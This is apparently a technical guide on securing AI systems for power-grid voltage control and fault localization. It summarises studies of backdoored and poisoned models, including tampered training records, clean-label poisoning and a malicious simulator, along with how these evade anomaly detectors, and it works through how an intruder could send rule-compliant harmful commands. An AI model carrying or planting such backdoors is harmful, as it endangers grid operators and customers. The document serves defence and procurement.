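Bai, Wang and Li (2022), in *Physics-Constrained Backdoor Attacks on Power System Fault Localization*, planted backdoors in models that identify which transmission line has a fault. The models were trained on 80% of 1,642 cases simulated on a standard 68-bus test network (a bus is a point where lines meet), and chose among 86 fault locations and a normal condition. The trigger changed only one input value, within limits set by Ohm's law and the equipment's ratings, to make checks for bad data less likely to flag it.

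When 10% of the training records (about 130) contained the trigger, all three types of model assigned, on average, more than 98.4% of triggered cases to the line the attackers had chosen. Accuracy on clean cases fell by 0.04% for a simple neural network, 1.81% for a convolutional network and 9.31% for a support vector machine, an older method. The test set held about 330 cases, so a fall of 1.81% means about six more mistakes. A buyer could easily attribute that to chance, and without a clean model for comparison would not know that accuracy had fallen.

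In *Mind the Intention*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) put a backdoor in a model that forecasts solar power and other local resources a day ahead. Conventional optimization software then acted on the forecasts for four simulated feeders of 13 to 123 buses. For volt/VAR control, the share of voltages outside 0.95 to 1.05 p.u. averaged 0.124% with a clean model and 0.795% with the backdoored model when triggered. The backdoored model remained accurate on clean inputs, with a mean squared error of 0.050 on the 33-bus feeder, against 0.046 for the clean model.

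Their case study used a more complex task, with batteries and electric cars on the 33-bus feeder. The false forecast overstated solar power, so the software charged the batteries too little beforehand. In the evening it had to interrupt car charging and buy power at peak prices. Tap positions and capacitor settings did not change. When the researchers assumed that the utility could not interrupt charging, the software found no workable schedule. Like the load forecast in the inventory, this model caused harm without permission to command anything.

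Both results show that the attack works in simulations where the attacker can alter the training data and later insert the trigger. They do not establish how often a real intruder would have both kinds of access.

### What screening catches and misses

Chen and colleagues also tested whether existing tools could detect their attack. They trained two anomaly detectors on clean data and scored them by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. The detectors scored about 0.50 on the new attack, compared with 0.78 and 0.82 on an older, cruder poisoning method. Physical checks flagged some data from two other earlier attacks, such as solar panels producing power at night, but almost none from the new attack.

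Checking labels can also miss tampering. Jean and Kuniyilh (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, altered the readings in some normal records but left their correct "no fault" labels in place. The model learned to treat the altered pattern as a sign that nothing was wrong, and comparing the labels with repair reports would have found no discrepancy. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one simulated 123-bus feeder and the paper gives no overall success rate for the attack. Accuracy on clean data was reported as 0.84 with the backdoor and 0.87 without it.

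Screening the training data is worth the small effort because it finds honest mistakes and careless tampering. But tampered data can pass screening, so controlling who can write to the training records deserves more of the budget. Adversarial training, which exposes a model to false inputs as it learns, does not solve the problem of tampered data either, because developers cannot train the model against a trigger they do not know.

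### When the simulator is the attacker's tool

An attacker can poison a reinforcement-learning policy by tampering with the simulator used to train it, even though there is no fixed set of labeled records to alter. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) showed this with robots and video games. The altered simulator occasionally displayed a trigger. If the learner then failed to take the attacker's chosen action, the simulator replaced its commands with random ones for a while, which led to poor scores. The learner therefore learned to take that action when the trigger appeared, although the attacker never changed the scoring.

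In three simulated robot tasks, with the trigger in 1% of time steps, the trained robots took the attacker's chosen action in more than 92% of triggered states. Their normal performance stayed close to that of untampered robots. The backdoor also worked on real robots after training in simulation. The percentages may differ for a voltage controller, but the utility is in a similar position because it trains on software that someone else wrote.

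Existing defenses are weak against a tampered simulator because most of them need clean data for comparison, which the simulator doesn't produce. Rathbun and colleagues recommend simulators whose code the user can inspect, but they acknowledge that inspection can miss tampering and that an attacker could disguise it as domain randomization.

Grid developers have an advantage over robot developers because two correct power-flow programs should give almost the same voltages for the same loads and equipment settings. The developer can therefore log each training step, including any random changes, and check a random sample by replaying it in a second, independent simulator. If 1% of steps are false, a sample of 1,000 would contain about ten false steps. Rathbun and colleagues did not test this check, and it works only if the second program is free of the same tampering.

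### The build system and outside components

The build system turns code, data and settings into the files that go into service. Anyone who controls it can change the product after every review has passed. It should run separately from office email and web browsing, use short-lived credentials, and accept changes only after a second person has approved them. Rebuilding the software on a separate machine and comparing the results is a useful test. Conventional code can be made to match exactly, but model training often involves small random differences, so the models have to be compared by their behavior, such as the commands they give for the same year of recorded grid data.

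Most of the code in a machine-learning product comes from outside libraries. Developers should fix the exact version of each library, obtain it from a known source and check its hash, so that the build cannot silently pick up a newer copy. Pretrained models need more care than code because no one can tell how a model will behave by reading its file. Some model file formats can also contain programs that run when the file is opened. A format that stores only numbers prevents this, but the model may still contain a backdoor.

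A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a product's components, so a utility can find out within minutes whether a newly discovered flaw affects the product. CISA notes that the minimum contents are the same for AI as for other software. A minimal SBOM may therefore name the library that runs a model but leave out where the model came from. The utility should ask for the model's origin, version and hash, and for the sources of its training data. A G7 working group has proposed additional entries for AI systems.

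### A signed release, with a replaceable signature

A release is the exact set of files to install: the model, the code that runs it, and the settings. Its manifest lists each file with its hash. The manifest also gives the hashes of the training data and simulator, which the developer keeps. The release manager signs the manifest with a private key. Before loading anything, the controller checks the signature with the matching public key, then recomputes the hashes of the files it received. If someone has substituted another model, its hash will not match the one in the manifest, and the controller will not load it.

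Settings need signing as much as the model does. Changing a voltage target from 1.02 to 1.08 p.u. takes one edit to a text file and would do more harm than most backdoors. But a signature shows only who approved the files and that no one has changed them since, so it can't reveal whether the model was poisoned before it was signed.

FERC's audit staff explain that, for rated systems on the bulk grid, CIP-010-4 requires a utility to verify the source and integrity of software before changing the system's recorded configuration, if the supplier provides a way to check them. They found that this verification is extremely difficult for software running in a vendor's cloud.

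The signature method may become insecure before the equipment is replaced. A large enough quantum computer could forge the RSA and elliptic-curve signatures in common use today. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 5, 2026) reports that each company, while testing unreleased AI models, found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement names no algorithms, but says that the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers. Without the names, a utility cannot tell whether its own signatures are at risk, but it can make sure that every device that checks them will accept a new method and a new key without new hardware.

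The changeover is the hard part, because someone who can forge the old signatures can also forge the instruction to trust a new key. Utilities should install the new keys before the old signatures can be forged, or send a technician to install them on site. In the meantime, a release can carry two signatures made by different methods, and devices that can check both should require both.

### Building, buying or customizing

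CISA lists three ways to obtain an AI system: develop it in house, buy it ready-made, or have a vendor adapt an existing product. An in-house team has somewhat less than the complete control over design that CISA describes, because it still depends on outside libraries and usually on an outside simulator. The team must also understand both power flow and machine learning, a combination that ERCOT found hard to staff.

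A vendor can spread the cost of a well-protected build system over many customers, but the utility receives a model whose training it did not observe, and one tampered release can reach every customer. Customizing a model can make it better suited to a particular feeder, but this exposes the utility's data to the vendor, and the original model may contain a hidden backdoor. *PNAct* (2025), a study of backdoors in reinforcement learning with safety constraints, considers this situation, in which a user downloads a pretrained model and perhaps adjusts it before use.

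Most utilities will probably do better to buy or customize their first voltage controller than to build it. They should withhold one year of recorded data from the vendor and run the acceptance tests on that data themselves. A utility without the staff to do this can hire a tester independent of the vendor.

A utility remains responsible for work it outsources. FERC's auditors describe a utility that hired a contractor to keep its firewall rules up to date. The contractor did not do it, unnecessary connections stayed open, and the utility had no controls that would have revealed this in time.

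### Contract terms that matter

Much of the evidence described above belongs to the vendor, so a buyer will see it only if the contract requires the vendor to share it. Most of the terms below follow CISA's advice, and the checks are suggestions.

| Term | What the vendor agrees to | How the utility can check |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of embedded AI | List every model in the product, what it does and where it runs | Compare the list with the product's files and network traffic |
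| Software bill of materials | Supply one with each release, including model and data origins | Match its hashes to the delivered files |
| Notice of model changes | Give notice before any change to a model, even if the product's version number stays the same | Compare model hashes every month |
| Notice of misbehavior | Report any sign that the AI can give wrong advice or take a wrong action, including at other customers | Ask for past notices before signing |
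| Limits on data use | Train on operational data only with written permission; state where the data go, how they are encrypted and who stores them | Review transfer logs; require deletion of data, and of models trained without permission |
| Operation without a vendor cloud | Keep all control functions working on the utility's premises | Disconnect the internet for a week of testing |
| Off switch | Let the utility disable each AI feature by itself | Use the switch during acceptance tests |

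The term most likely to be missing from a standard software contract is one that requires the vendor to tell customers when the AI system misbehaves. Vendors are used to reporting security flaws that let an outsider break in. If one customer finds that a control policy wears out tap changers on cold mornings, every other customer needs to know, even though the policy has no such flaw.

Buyers should also be wary of a general promise of compliance. FERC's auditors found vendors claiming that their cloud services met the CIP standards when the services met only some of them. In two cases, utilities had no written agreement on who was responsible for which security controls in their cloud services.

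### What the frameworks add

CISA's joint guidance divides a system's life into secure design, procurement or development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. Its main contribution is advising the owner, AI maker, equipment supplier and integrator to agree in advance on who does what at each stage, including updates after installation, which otherwise tend to be no one's responsibility.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) for the development work. The draft *SSDF Version 1.2* (2025) describes it as a core set of high-level practices that developers can add to their existing process. NIST published version 1.1 in 2022 and a companion for generative AI and large general-purpose models in 2024. A small voltage-control policy is outside the companion's scope, but the practice of confirming the integrity of training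 data applies just as well.

IEC 62443-4-1 is an international standard for companies that make industrial control products. It covers how they specify security requirements, design, code and test products, handle reported flaws and issue updates. A supplier can have an independent body certify its process, so a buyer doesn't have to rely on the supplier's word alone. The certificate covers that process, not any particular model, and the standard predates the current use of machine learning, so a buyer still has to ask about training data and simulators separately.

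CIP-013 is legally binding, but only for high- and medium-impact systems, and most distribution equipment is exempt. NERC's *CIP-013-3* (2022), a draft of the next version, lists six points that a utility's purchasing process must address: notice of incidents, joint response to them, notice when a vendor's staff should lose access, disclosure of known vulnerabilities, verification of software, and control of vendor remote access. None of them mentions AI. Auditors do not judge the contract terms or whether the vendor keeps to them. A utility can therefore comply with CIP-013 and still have a contract that doesn't require the vendor to give notice of model changes.

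The standard is due to become stricter. In Order No. 912, FERC (2025) told NERC to close gaps in how utilities identify and respond to supply-chain risks, but declined to require utilities to verify what vendors tell them. According to *2025-06 Project Update* (Johnson, 2026), the draft CIP-013-4 would require a new risk assessment before deployment if the last one is more than 24 months old for high-impact systems, or 36 months old for medium-impact ones. A vendor could replace its model several times in 36 months. The draft also calls for reassessment after deployment, and a utility could sensibly reassess whenever the vendor replaces the model.

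### A release checklist for a voltage controller

Suppose a utility is about to approve a volt/VAR policy that would be allowed to act automatically, within limits, on 12 feeders. The values and results are illustrative.

| Check | Acceptance value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Taps, capacitors and inverter settings only; no breakers | Pass |
| Training data | Every file has a named source and a matching hash | Pass, 212 of 212 |
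| Energy cross-check | Metered energy plus losses within 3% of the substation total each month | Pass, largest gap 2.1% |
| Simulator accuracy | On every feeder, 95% of replayed voltages within 0.005 p.u. of the reading | **Fail**, 88% on feeder 7 |
| Simulator integrity | 1,000 logged steps agree with a second simulator | Pass |
| Voltage | No feeder out of range for more than 12 hours in an unseen year | Pass, worst feeder 10 hours |
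| Tap wear | No more than 20 movements a day per regulator | Pass, highest 14 |
| Outside components | All in the SBOM, with no serious known flaw left open | Pass |
| Signature | Controller rejects altered model, code and settings files | Pass, 3 of 3 |
| Key replacement | Test device accepts a new signature method, then rejects the old one | Pass |
| Vendor cloud | Seven days without internet, with no loss of control functions | Pass |
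| Off switch | Conventional control takes over within 10 seconds | Pass, 4 seconds |

The release fails, even though the developers' simulations show good voltage results on all 12 feeders. The simulator is wrong for feeder 7. An engineer finds that a crew rebuilt part of the line two years ago and the network model still has the old wire.

Correcting the network model changes what the policy learns, so the developers must retrain the policy, compute new hashes and repeat every check that involves it. In the meantime, the utility could install the current policy on the other 11 feeders, since they passed. It would first have to exclude feeder 7 in the settings file, test that the policy sends no commands there, and sign the result as a new release.

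## Separating the AI from the operational network

After a release passes its checks, the utility must decide where on the network to install it and which connections to allow. An AI system needs a steady supply of grid data, and any link that carries this data could also let an intruder through. CISA advises utilities to arrange these links so that the AI does not become "a persistent attack path into OT" (operational technology). This is fairly easy for an outage detector that only reads data, but much harder for a voltage controller, which must send settings back.

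### How utilities divide a network

The zone-and-conduit method comes from the IEC 62443 standards. Engineers record what each conduit between zones carries, in which direction, and why. An AI server should usually have its own zone because it runs a lot of outside code and often needs vendor support. A shared network would expose the DMS to both.

A firewall controls a conduit by comparing the source, destination and type of each connection with a list of rules. It should block any connection that no rule allows. But an allowed connection can still carry a harmful command, and anyone who takes over the firewall's administrator account can rewrite the rules.

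Utilities usually place a small demilitarized zone (DMZ) between the office and control networks. No connection runs straight through it. The control network copies its readings to a server in the DMZ, and office staff read the copy. An intruder who takes over that server must still get past a second firewall to reach the control network.

People who work on OT equipment remotely go through a jump host, a closely guarded computer that they must log in to first. The utility can require a second proof of identity there and record every session. But an intruder who logs in with an engineer's credentials looks like the engineer.

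A one-way gateway, or data diode, uses hardware to make data flow in one direction only, so an attacker with a stolen password cannot reverse the flow. A common design is an optical fiber with a transmitter at the OT end and only a receiver at the other. Because the receiver cannot send a request for lost data, the sender numbers its messages and often sends them more than once, and the receiver flags any gaps. The gateway protects the equipment behind it but does not check the data, so false readings can still pass through.

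### Outage detectors and advisers need only an outward path

An outage detector that dispatchers read on a screen can run in an AI zone separate from the operational technology (OT) zone. A server in the OT zone sends breaker status to the AI zone through a one-way gateway, while customer calls and meters' last-gasp messages arrive from the office side. The detector combines them and displays the likely location of the fault. An intruder who takes over the detector can hide an outage or invent one, but has no network path to the grid's switches.

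If the dispatcher's computer connects to both the AI zone and the DMS, an intruder may be able to use it to cross from one to the other. A separate display on the AI zone's network avoids this problem and adds only the cost of a monitor.

An adviser that recommends voltage settings can use the same layout, with the operator typing the chosen setting into the DMS. Typing is slow and causes errors, such as 1.20 instead of 1.02, so the DMS should reject impossible values whoever enters them. Vendors may offer an "accept" button to save the typing, but that button turns the adviser into an operator-approved system, which the utility must protect as it would a voltage controller.

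Removable media can also undo the separation. An engineer who carries recommendations or new model files into the OT zone on a USB stick bypasses the firewall. The utility should scan such media on a separate computer, check the signature on every file and record who brought it in.

### Why closed-loop control needs a way back

A closed-loop voltage controller must send its settings to the equipment, so one-way export is not enough. The easiest fix is to put the AI inside the OT zone, but then an intruder who takes over the AI is in the same zone as the DMS.

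Another option is a firewall rule that lets the AI server connect to SCADA. An ordinary rule controls which computers may communicate but not which commands they send, so a connection used to move a tap might also be used to open a breaker. Some industrial firewalls can read SCADA messages and block certain types, but few can distinguish a reasonable tap position from a harmful one.

It is safer if the AI sends no commands and instead sends proposals to a command broker, which is software that the utility controls. The proposals can be in a form too simple to carry anything else.

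### A broker between the AI and the DMS

If the broker runs on its own server in a DMZ between the AI zone and the OT zone, one round of voltage control takes six steps.

1. Every 60 seconds, a server in the OT zone pushes the readings the policy needs through a one-way gateway. They arrive at a staging server in the AI zone, which logs each transfer.
2. The policy calculates new settings. It sends each one to the broker as a short message that contains a device number, a proposed value, the time of the readings it used and a sequence number.
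3. The broker compares the message with its rules. If the message breaks one, the broker discards it and alerts an operator.
4. Every 30 seconds, the DMS connects to the broker and collects the accepted proposals. The firewall blocks any connection that starts from the other side.
5. The DMS checks what the proposals would do to the feeder as a whole, using the command filter, and sends the remaining commands through SCADA.
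6. The next export shows the AI the new equipment positions.

Only the DMS communicates with field equipment, through SCADA. The AI has no account on the DMS, on SCADA or on any field device.

The table gives illustrative broker rules for one feeder.

| Device | Values the broker accepts | Fastest change it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Tap within two steps of the position an operator last approved | One step every 10 minutes, 20 steps a day |
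| Capacitor bank | On or off | Four changes a day |
| Inverter group | −0.25 to +0.25 p.u. of reactive power | 0.05 p.u. every 5 minutes |
| Anything else, including the feeder's circuit breaker | None | None |

If an operator last approved tap position +1 and the regulator is still there, the broker accepts a proposal for +2. It rejects +3 because that is two steps at once, although the policy can reach +3 ten minutes later. It always rejects +4. It also rejects any message about the circuit breaker, because the breaker is not on the list.

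To apply these rules, the broker needs a trustworthy record of the current and approved positions. The DMS should supply both each time it connects. If the broker took them from the AI's messages, an intruder could move the limits by lying about the starting point.

The round trip from a change on the feeder to a response can take up to 100 seconds: 60 for the next export, 5 for the policy, 30 for collection and 5 for SCADA. That is acceptable for a tap changer, which normally waits minutes between movements. It is much too slow for an inverter responding to a passing cloud, so the inverter should keep following its own local curve. The broker discards proposals that are based on readings more than three minutes old or that repeat a sequence number, which prevents someone from recording valid messages and replaying them.

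CISA recommends push-based or brokered designs, with one-way transfer and audited staging buffers, for moving data out of operational technology (OT) networks. Using a broker to send settings back in goes beyond that advice, so a utility should not present the return path as endorsed by CISA.

### What an intruder in the AI zone could still do

Signatures can't stop an attacker who fully controls the AI server, because that control includes any key the server uses to sign messages. But the broker's rules still apply, so the attacker's best option is to send harmful proposals that obey them.

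In this example, the feeder has a reactance of 0.04 p.u. and a voltage of 1.02 at its far end. The attacker raises the tap by two steps, switches on a capacitor bank that supplies 0.5 of reactive power, and moves the inverters from 0 to 0.25.

Tap: 2 × 0.00625 = 0.0125

Capacitor: 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02

Inverters: 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01

New voltage: 1.02 + 0.0125 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 1.0625

Every message complies with the table, yet within half an hour the voltage is well above the limit of 1.05. The broker has no model of the feeder and cannot add up these effects, so the DMS has to check the proposals together before it sends anything.

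The attacker could also send nothing while the voltage falls, so the DMS needs to have a low-voltage alarm and treat a long silence from the AI as a fault. Repeated tap movements are a smaller concern because the broker limits them to 20 a day.

Stolen data may be the more lasting loss. CISA notes that network diagrams, equipment lists and similar engineering records stay valuable to attackers. The export should contain only what the policy uses, without maps or customers' names. The utility should also restrict and log the AI zone's outgoing connections, so that it notices if data is sent to an unfamiliar address.

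The most dangerous possibility is a flaw in the broker that lets an attacker run code on it. Messages are short and fixed in length, with no files or free text, because complicated input gives an attacker more chances to find such a flaw. Staff should be able to change the broker's rules only from the OT side, and a second person should approve each change. If an attacker does take control of the broker, a firewall still blocks connections into OT, and the DMS checks each proposal again.

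In this design, SCADA collects the operators' readings without passing them through the AI zone, so an attacker in that zone cannot hide the rising voltage. The operators will see it and can turn the AI off.

### Substation, control center or cloud

An AI system can run in a substation, in the control center or in the cloud. The table compares these options for voltage control and lists typical delays, which are not guaranteed.

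| | Substation | Control center | Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Often under a second | Seconds to about two minutes | The control center's delay, plus about 0.1 seconds of internet travel and sometimes much more |
| Exposure | Small computers at many sites, hard to guard and update | One guarded site, but a single fault can affect every feeder | Adds the accounts, staff and systems of the provider and vendor |
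| If the connection fails | The AI keeps running on local readings | Feeders cut off from the center lose the AI | Every feeder loses the AI at once |

CISA warns that putting AI in a cloud-based SCADA system may delay data. For tap changers, a 0.1-second delay adds almost nothing to a 100-second cycle. Losing the connection is a bigger problem. A link that works 99.9% of the time is down for about nine hours a year, probably including time during storms, when the utility needs it most. If conventional control does not take over smoothly, those hours could cancel the AI's small advantage over better capacitor settings.

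The US Department of Energy published voluntary guidance on this choice, the Energy Sector Cloud Cybersecurity Profile, on December 1, 2026. Ampyx Cyber's *DOE Cloud Cybersecurity Profile* explains that the guidance covers two arrangements. A utility can run its own OT software on computing rented from a cloud provider, or it can buy a finished service from a vendor, which may rent computing from another company. Both arrangements make the utility dependent on outside connections and third parties. With a finished service, the utility may not be able to see which other companies the vendor relies on.

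The profile has four stages: evaluate, plan, implement and maintain. The evaluation ends in a formal decision on whether to go ahead, and deciding to change nothing is an acceptable result. Most of the profile's 244 pages describe risks and the controls that reduce them. The profile lists controls for the cloud provider separately in 56 places, and a buyer could send those lists to a vendor before signing a contract. According to its disclaimer, the profile is not for regulatory use, so following it does not show compliance with NERC CIP.

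The control center is usually the best place to run a policy that controls whole feeders. A small policy for a single regulator can run in the substation if the utility can update it safely. The cloud is suitable for training, which needs past data but no live connection to equipment. The utility then imports the trained model as a signed release. A utility that runs closed-loop control from the cloud should keep the broker, its rules and the conventional fallback on its own premises.

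### The attack on Polish energy sites

An attack in Poland shows how segmentation can fail in practice. On December 29, 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms, two plants that produce both heat and electricity, and a manufacturer. Poland's national computer emergency response team investigated. Its reports mention no AI controller at any of the sites, so the case is evidence about dividing networks and not about AI. (The team does think that a language model probably wrote part of the file-destroying script used on the manufacturer.)

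According to CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*, published in January 2026, each farm used a single device as both its firewall and its remote-access gateway. The device accepted logins from the internet without multi-factor authentication. Many farms had segmented their internal networks, but the attackers had administrator rights on the device that kept the segments apart, so they could use an account with access to every segment or grant themselves that access. Much of the equipment behind the firewall still had its default passwords.

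The attackers damaged the remote terminal units, which distribution companies use to monitor and control the farms from a distance. The companies lost contact with the farms, but the turbines and panels kept generating because they did not need that contact to run. CERT Polska judged that the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation. It also found that losing all 30 farms would not have made the Polish grid unstable at the time.

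One barrier limited the damage somewhat. Polish distribution companies usually require farms to communicate with their SCADA systems over a serial link, a simple connection that carries only control messages. This makes it harder for someone who has taken over a farm to reach the distribution company's network. The attackers found a different route, which CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* described in August 2026.

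At one wind farm, the cellular router that carried the serial traffic had a second connection to the farm's internal network, for administration. The distribution company had set rules for the serial link but none for this connection. The attackers used this connection to log in to the router and enter a private cellular network that the distribution company managed. A configuration error let any device on that network contact any other. The attackers found a controller at a plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people. The controller still had its default password and was connected to the plant's control systems.

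The attackers explored the plant's network for a week. On December 29 they stopped several industrial controllers and locked them with a password, which shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system. Plant staff at first blamed contractors who were on site that day. Operators reset the controllers and reloaded the control programs from backups, starting while the attackers were still on the network. Customers did not lose heat or electricity.

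Several login attempts on the plant's main firewall had failed, but by then the attackers were already behind it. To the investigators' knowledge, this was the first real attack to enter an OT network through a private cellular network. They found that the same configuration error is common in Poland and believe it is widespread elsewhere.

At the larger plant, which heats the homes of nearly half a million customers, some bookmarks in the remote-access portal contained saved credentials, so the attackers could open a jump host without entering another password. From there they used the same remote-desktop software as the staff, which made them hard to notice. Security software on individual computers eventually stopped the destructive program, after it had started on more than 100 of them.

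Usable backups, quick work by operators and equipment that could run without remote control therefore did more than segmentation to keep the power and heat on. Segmentation still has value, since the serial links probably protected the distribution companies. But the same device should not both admit remote users and separate the zones behind it, because one stolen account then defeats both protections. A good reason to use a hardware one-way gateway for data export is that it has no rules that someone with a stolen account could change.

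CERT Polska's advice on private cellular networks also applies to an AI vendor's support link. A utility that doesn't control such a network should trust it no more than it trusts the internet. It should block connections between devices that have no need to communicate, allow only listed traffic into the operational network and keep administration pages off the link. The utility should also include the link in its penetration tests.

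### Zero trust without locking out the operators

Zero trust is a security approach for networks that may already contain an intruder. Being inside the network gives a computer no special access. Each user and device must prove its identity and receives only the permissions it needs. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with four other US government departments and agencies, applies this approach to industrial equipment. It warns that segmentation, or dividing a network into separate zones, is not enough on its own, because people misconfigure networks, write rules that allow too much and find ways to cross between supposedly isolated systems.

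The guide also advises against applying office security measures unchanged. Many older field devices cannot check who is sending a command, and others must respond so quickly that an extra login step could disrupt the physical process. In these cases, CISA recommends compensating controls above the device, and the command broker is one example.

Several of its recommendations would change how a utility sets up a voltage controller. Permissions can apply to individual data points, so a utility could let the DMS account that handles AI proposals read every voltage on a feeder but write only to the tap, capacitor and inverter settings. If that account could also write to the breaker, a flaw in the DMS software could defeat the protection the broker provides.

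Office and OT accounts should come from separate directories, the systems that store accounts and check passwords. CISA describes intruders who stole credentials from an office directory, and notes that shared directories or passwords give intruders a way into OT. The AI zone should also have separate accounts, none of which should work on the DMS. In its AI guidance, CISA also says the AI should have a distinct identity in the logs. This lets investigators tell its actions from those of a person or an ordinary program.

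Strict access control could cause an accident if it locks out an operator in an emergency. CISA therefore calls for short-lived, closely audited emergency accounts that work when the normal login system does not. An operator should never need the AI zone to switch to manual control. For the same reason, the guide recommends that each zone be able to keep its essential functions running without outside networks. A utility can test this by disconnecting the AI zone for an afternoon and checking that voltage control continues.

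### What CIP-005 and CIP-015 require

Some of these precautions are mandatory for high- and medium-impact systems on the bulk grid. CIP-005 requires utilities to place any of these systems that use ordinary network protocols inside an electronic security perimeter. Outside traffic must enter through identified access points, and the utility must have a reason for each connection it allows and block the rest. Staff who log in remotely must use encryption, multi-factor authentication and an intermediate system, which is CIP's term for a jump host. The utility must also be able to see when a vendor is connected and to cut the connection.

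An AI controller that meets the 15-minute test in CIP-002 is itself a rated system and needs a perimeter. The utility can give it a separate perimeter from the DMS and place the broker between the two, which satisfies the rule and keeps the zones apart. A utility might argue that the AI needs no rating because the broker's limits make it harmless, but it should get its regional reliability organization's view before relying on this argument.

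A perimeter does nothing about traffic between devices already inside it. CIP-015 requires utilities to collect data on this traffic, detect unusual activity and evaluate it. FERC approved the second version, CIP-015-2, on August 10, 2026, but the duties start in four stages on the schedule set by the first version. Ampyx Cyber's *The FERC Order and the Real Compliance Timeline* reports that some readers took the order's wording to mean that the duties began on the day of approval.

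| Date | What the utility must begin monitoring |
|---|---|
| October 1, 2028 | Networks inside the perimeters of high-impact systems, and of medium-impact systems at control centers that outside networks can reach |
| October 1, 2029 | Systems that control or monitor electronic and physical access at control centers, and the shared computing that supports them; CIP-015-2 replaces the first version |
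| October 1, 2030 | The remaining medium-impact systems that outside networks can reach, such as those in substations, with other devices inside their perimeters |
| October 1, 2031 | Access systems and supporting shared computing for those remaining sites |

A broker that controls what enters a perimeter would probably count as an access system, so a control center that uses one should plan to monitor it by October 2029. The standards set no deadline for monitoring most distribution equipment, but monitoring might have revealed the attackers in Poland, who spent a week inside the heating plant's network before they damaged anything.

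The broker design makes unusual traffic fairly easy to recognize because the DMS normally opens one connection every 30 seconds and receives a few short messages. A connection attempt in the other direction, a longer message or a proposal at the wrong time should raise an alarm. An intruder who sends permitted proposals on the normal schedule would not raise one, so the DMS still has to judge each proposal by its effect on the voltage.

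## Checking measurements before the AI uses them

The one-way gateway does not check the readings it carries, and a proposal based on a false reading may comply with every broker rule, so the utility must check readings before it exports them to the AI zone. The checks should run on the OT side, in software that the AI's accounts cannot change. The utility should also keep the original readings for investigators.

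### Authenticating the message

To authenticate a message, the meter uses a secret key to calculate a short code from the contents and sends the code with the message. The receiver repeats the calculation and discards the message if the codes differ. If each message also contains a counter, like the broker's sequence numbers, an attacker who controls a radio link or a router can't forge readings or replay old ones.

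Authentication does not help if the attacker controls the meter, has stolen its key or has tampered with the sensor's wiring, because the false value will then carry a valid authentication code. Many older field devices cannot calculate these codes. The utility can install a small gateway beside such a device to add them, which leaves only the short cable between the two unprotected. Authentication usually adds only milliseconds of delay, so the main burden is managing keys for thousands of devices.

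Coding the transmitted data can expose attacks that statistical detectors miss. In a simulation in *Secure Distributed Consensus Estimation under False Data Injection Attacks* (2025), a detector that used such coding caught an attack with 100% probability and few false alarms. Two statistical detectors flagged the attack hardly more often than they flagged normal data. The coding presumably has to stay secret, like an encryption key.

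### Range and rate limits

A range check rejects values that a working feeder could not produce, such as 1.80 p.u., and a rate check rejects changes that are too fast. Suppose the utility accepts readings from 0.85 to 1.15 p.u. and changes of up to 0.03 p.u. between readings 60 seconds apart. This rate limit allows a capacitor bank to add 0.02 p.u. while a tap moves one step.

In the false-reading attack described earlier, the attacker changed the voltage reading from its true value of 1.02 to 0.94. The false reading is within range, but the sudden fall of 0.08 fails the rate check. An attacker who instead lowers the reading by 0.002 a minute reaches 0.94 after 40 minutes and passes both checks.

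Das, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2025), in *Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems*, developed a more formal check that compares each new value with a weighted average of recent ones. They proved a limit on its false alarms when the attacker acts intermittently, and showed that it rarely misses attacks above a minimum size. Neither condition fits a slow, continuous ramp well.

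Real faults also cause sudden changes, so a reading that fails the rate check should still go to the outage detector, marked as suspect. The software should also flag a voltage that has not changed at all for an hour, because the sensor has probably frozen.

### Comparing neighboring meters

The voltage-drop formula, ΔV ≈ R·P + X·Q, relates the voltage readings at nearby points on a feeder. For example, if a short section with R = 0.004 and X = 0.008 carries P = 0.5 and Q = 0.25, the drop is about 0.004 p.u. If the upstream meter reads 1.020, the downstream meter should read about 1.016. A downstream reading of 0.94 is clearly wrong, even if the attacker lowered it slowly. But an attacker who lowers both readings by the same amount leaves the difference between them unchanged.

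Rafy, Hasan and Srivastava (2026), in *DynaTrust-VVC*, designed a defense for attacks on several neighboring meters at once. They simulated ten solar inverters on a standard 123-bus feeder. Each inverter had its own controller, which exchanged readings with three neighbors every minute. The controller predicted how much each neighbor's voltage should have changed, given the changes in real and reactive power nearby, and turned the error into a trust score:

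trust = exp(−ε²/2), where ε = |reported change − predicted change| / 0.020

If a neighbor reports a fall of 0.035 p.u. when the power readings predict no change, ε is 1.75 and its trust immediately drops from 1 to 0.22. Trust then recovers by 0.2% of the remaining gap each minute, so it takes almost six hours to regain half of the loss. Meanwhile, the controller gives that neighbor less weight when it tries to confirm a suspicious reading.

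In the main test, three meters started reading 0.035 too low at the same moment. The trust scores revealed the attack after one minute in all 27 runs, while the same system with fixed trust missed it in every run. Neither version gave a useful alarm when one meter's reading drifted slowly or repeated old data, although each of these attacks lasted four hours.

False alarms were frequent. During a harmless drop in solar output, the system wrongly flagged 10.7% of inverter-minutes, or about one of the ten inverters at any moment. The trust scores did not cause them, since the rate was 11.5% with fixed trust. The rate rose to 12.5% when the controllers' model of the feeder was wrong by up to 20%.

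The simulated attacks followed a fixed plan regardless of the defense and did not alter the power readings. An attacker who knew about the trust scores could try to falsify those readings to match the false voltages, but Rafy and colleagues did not test this.

### State estimation and the residual test

State estimation compares all the meters at once. Engineers write the relationship between the readings and the condition of the network as

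z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of m readings, and x is the list of n unknown quantities that describe the network, called its state. The matrix H gives the reading each meter should show for any state, and depends on how the lines connect and on their electrical properties. The meters' errors are e. If there are more readings than unknowns, the software can look for the state that fits them best. The usual choice is the weighted least-squares estimate,

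x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

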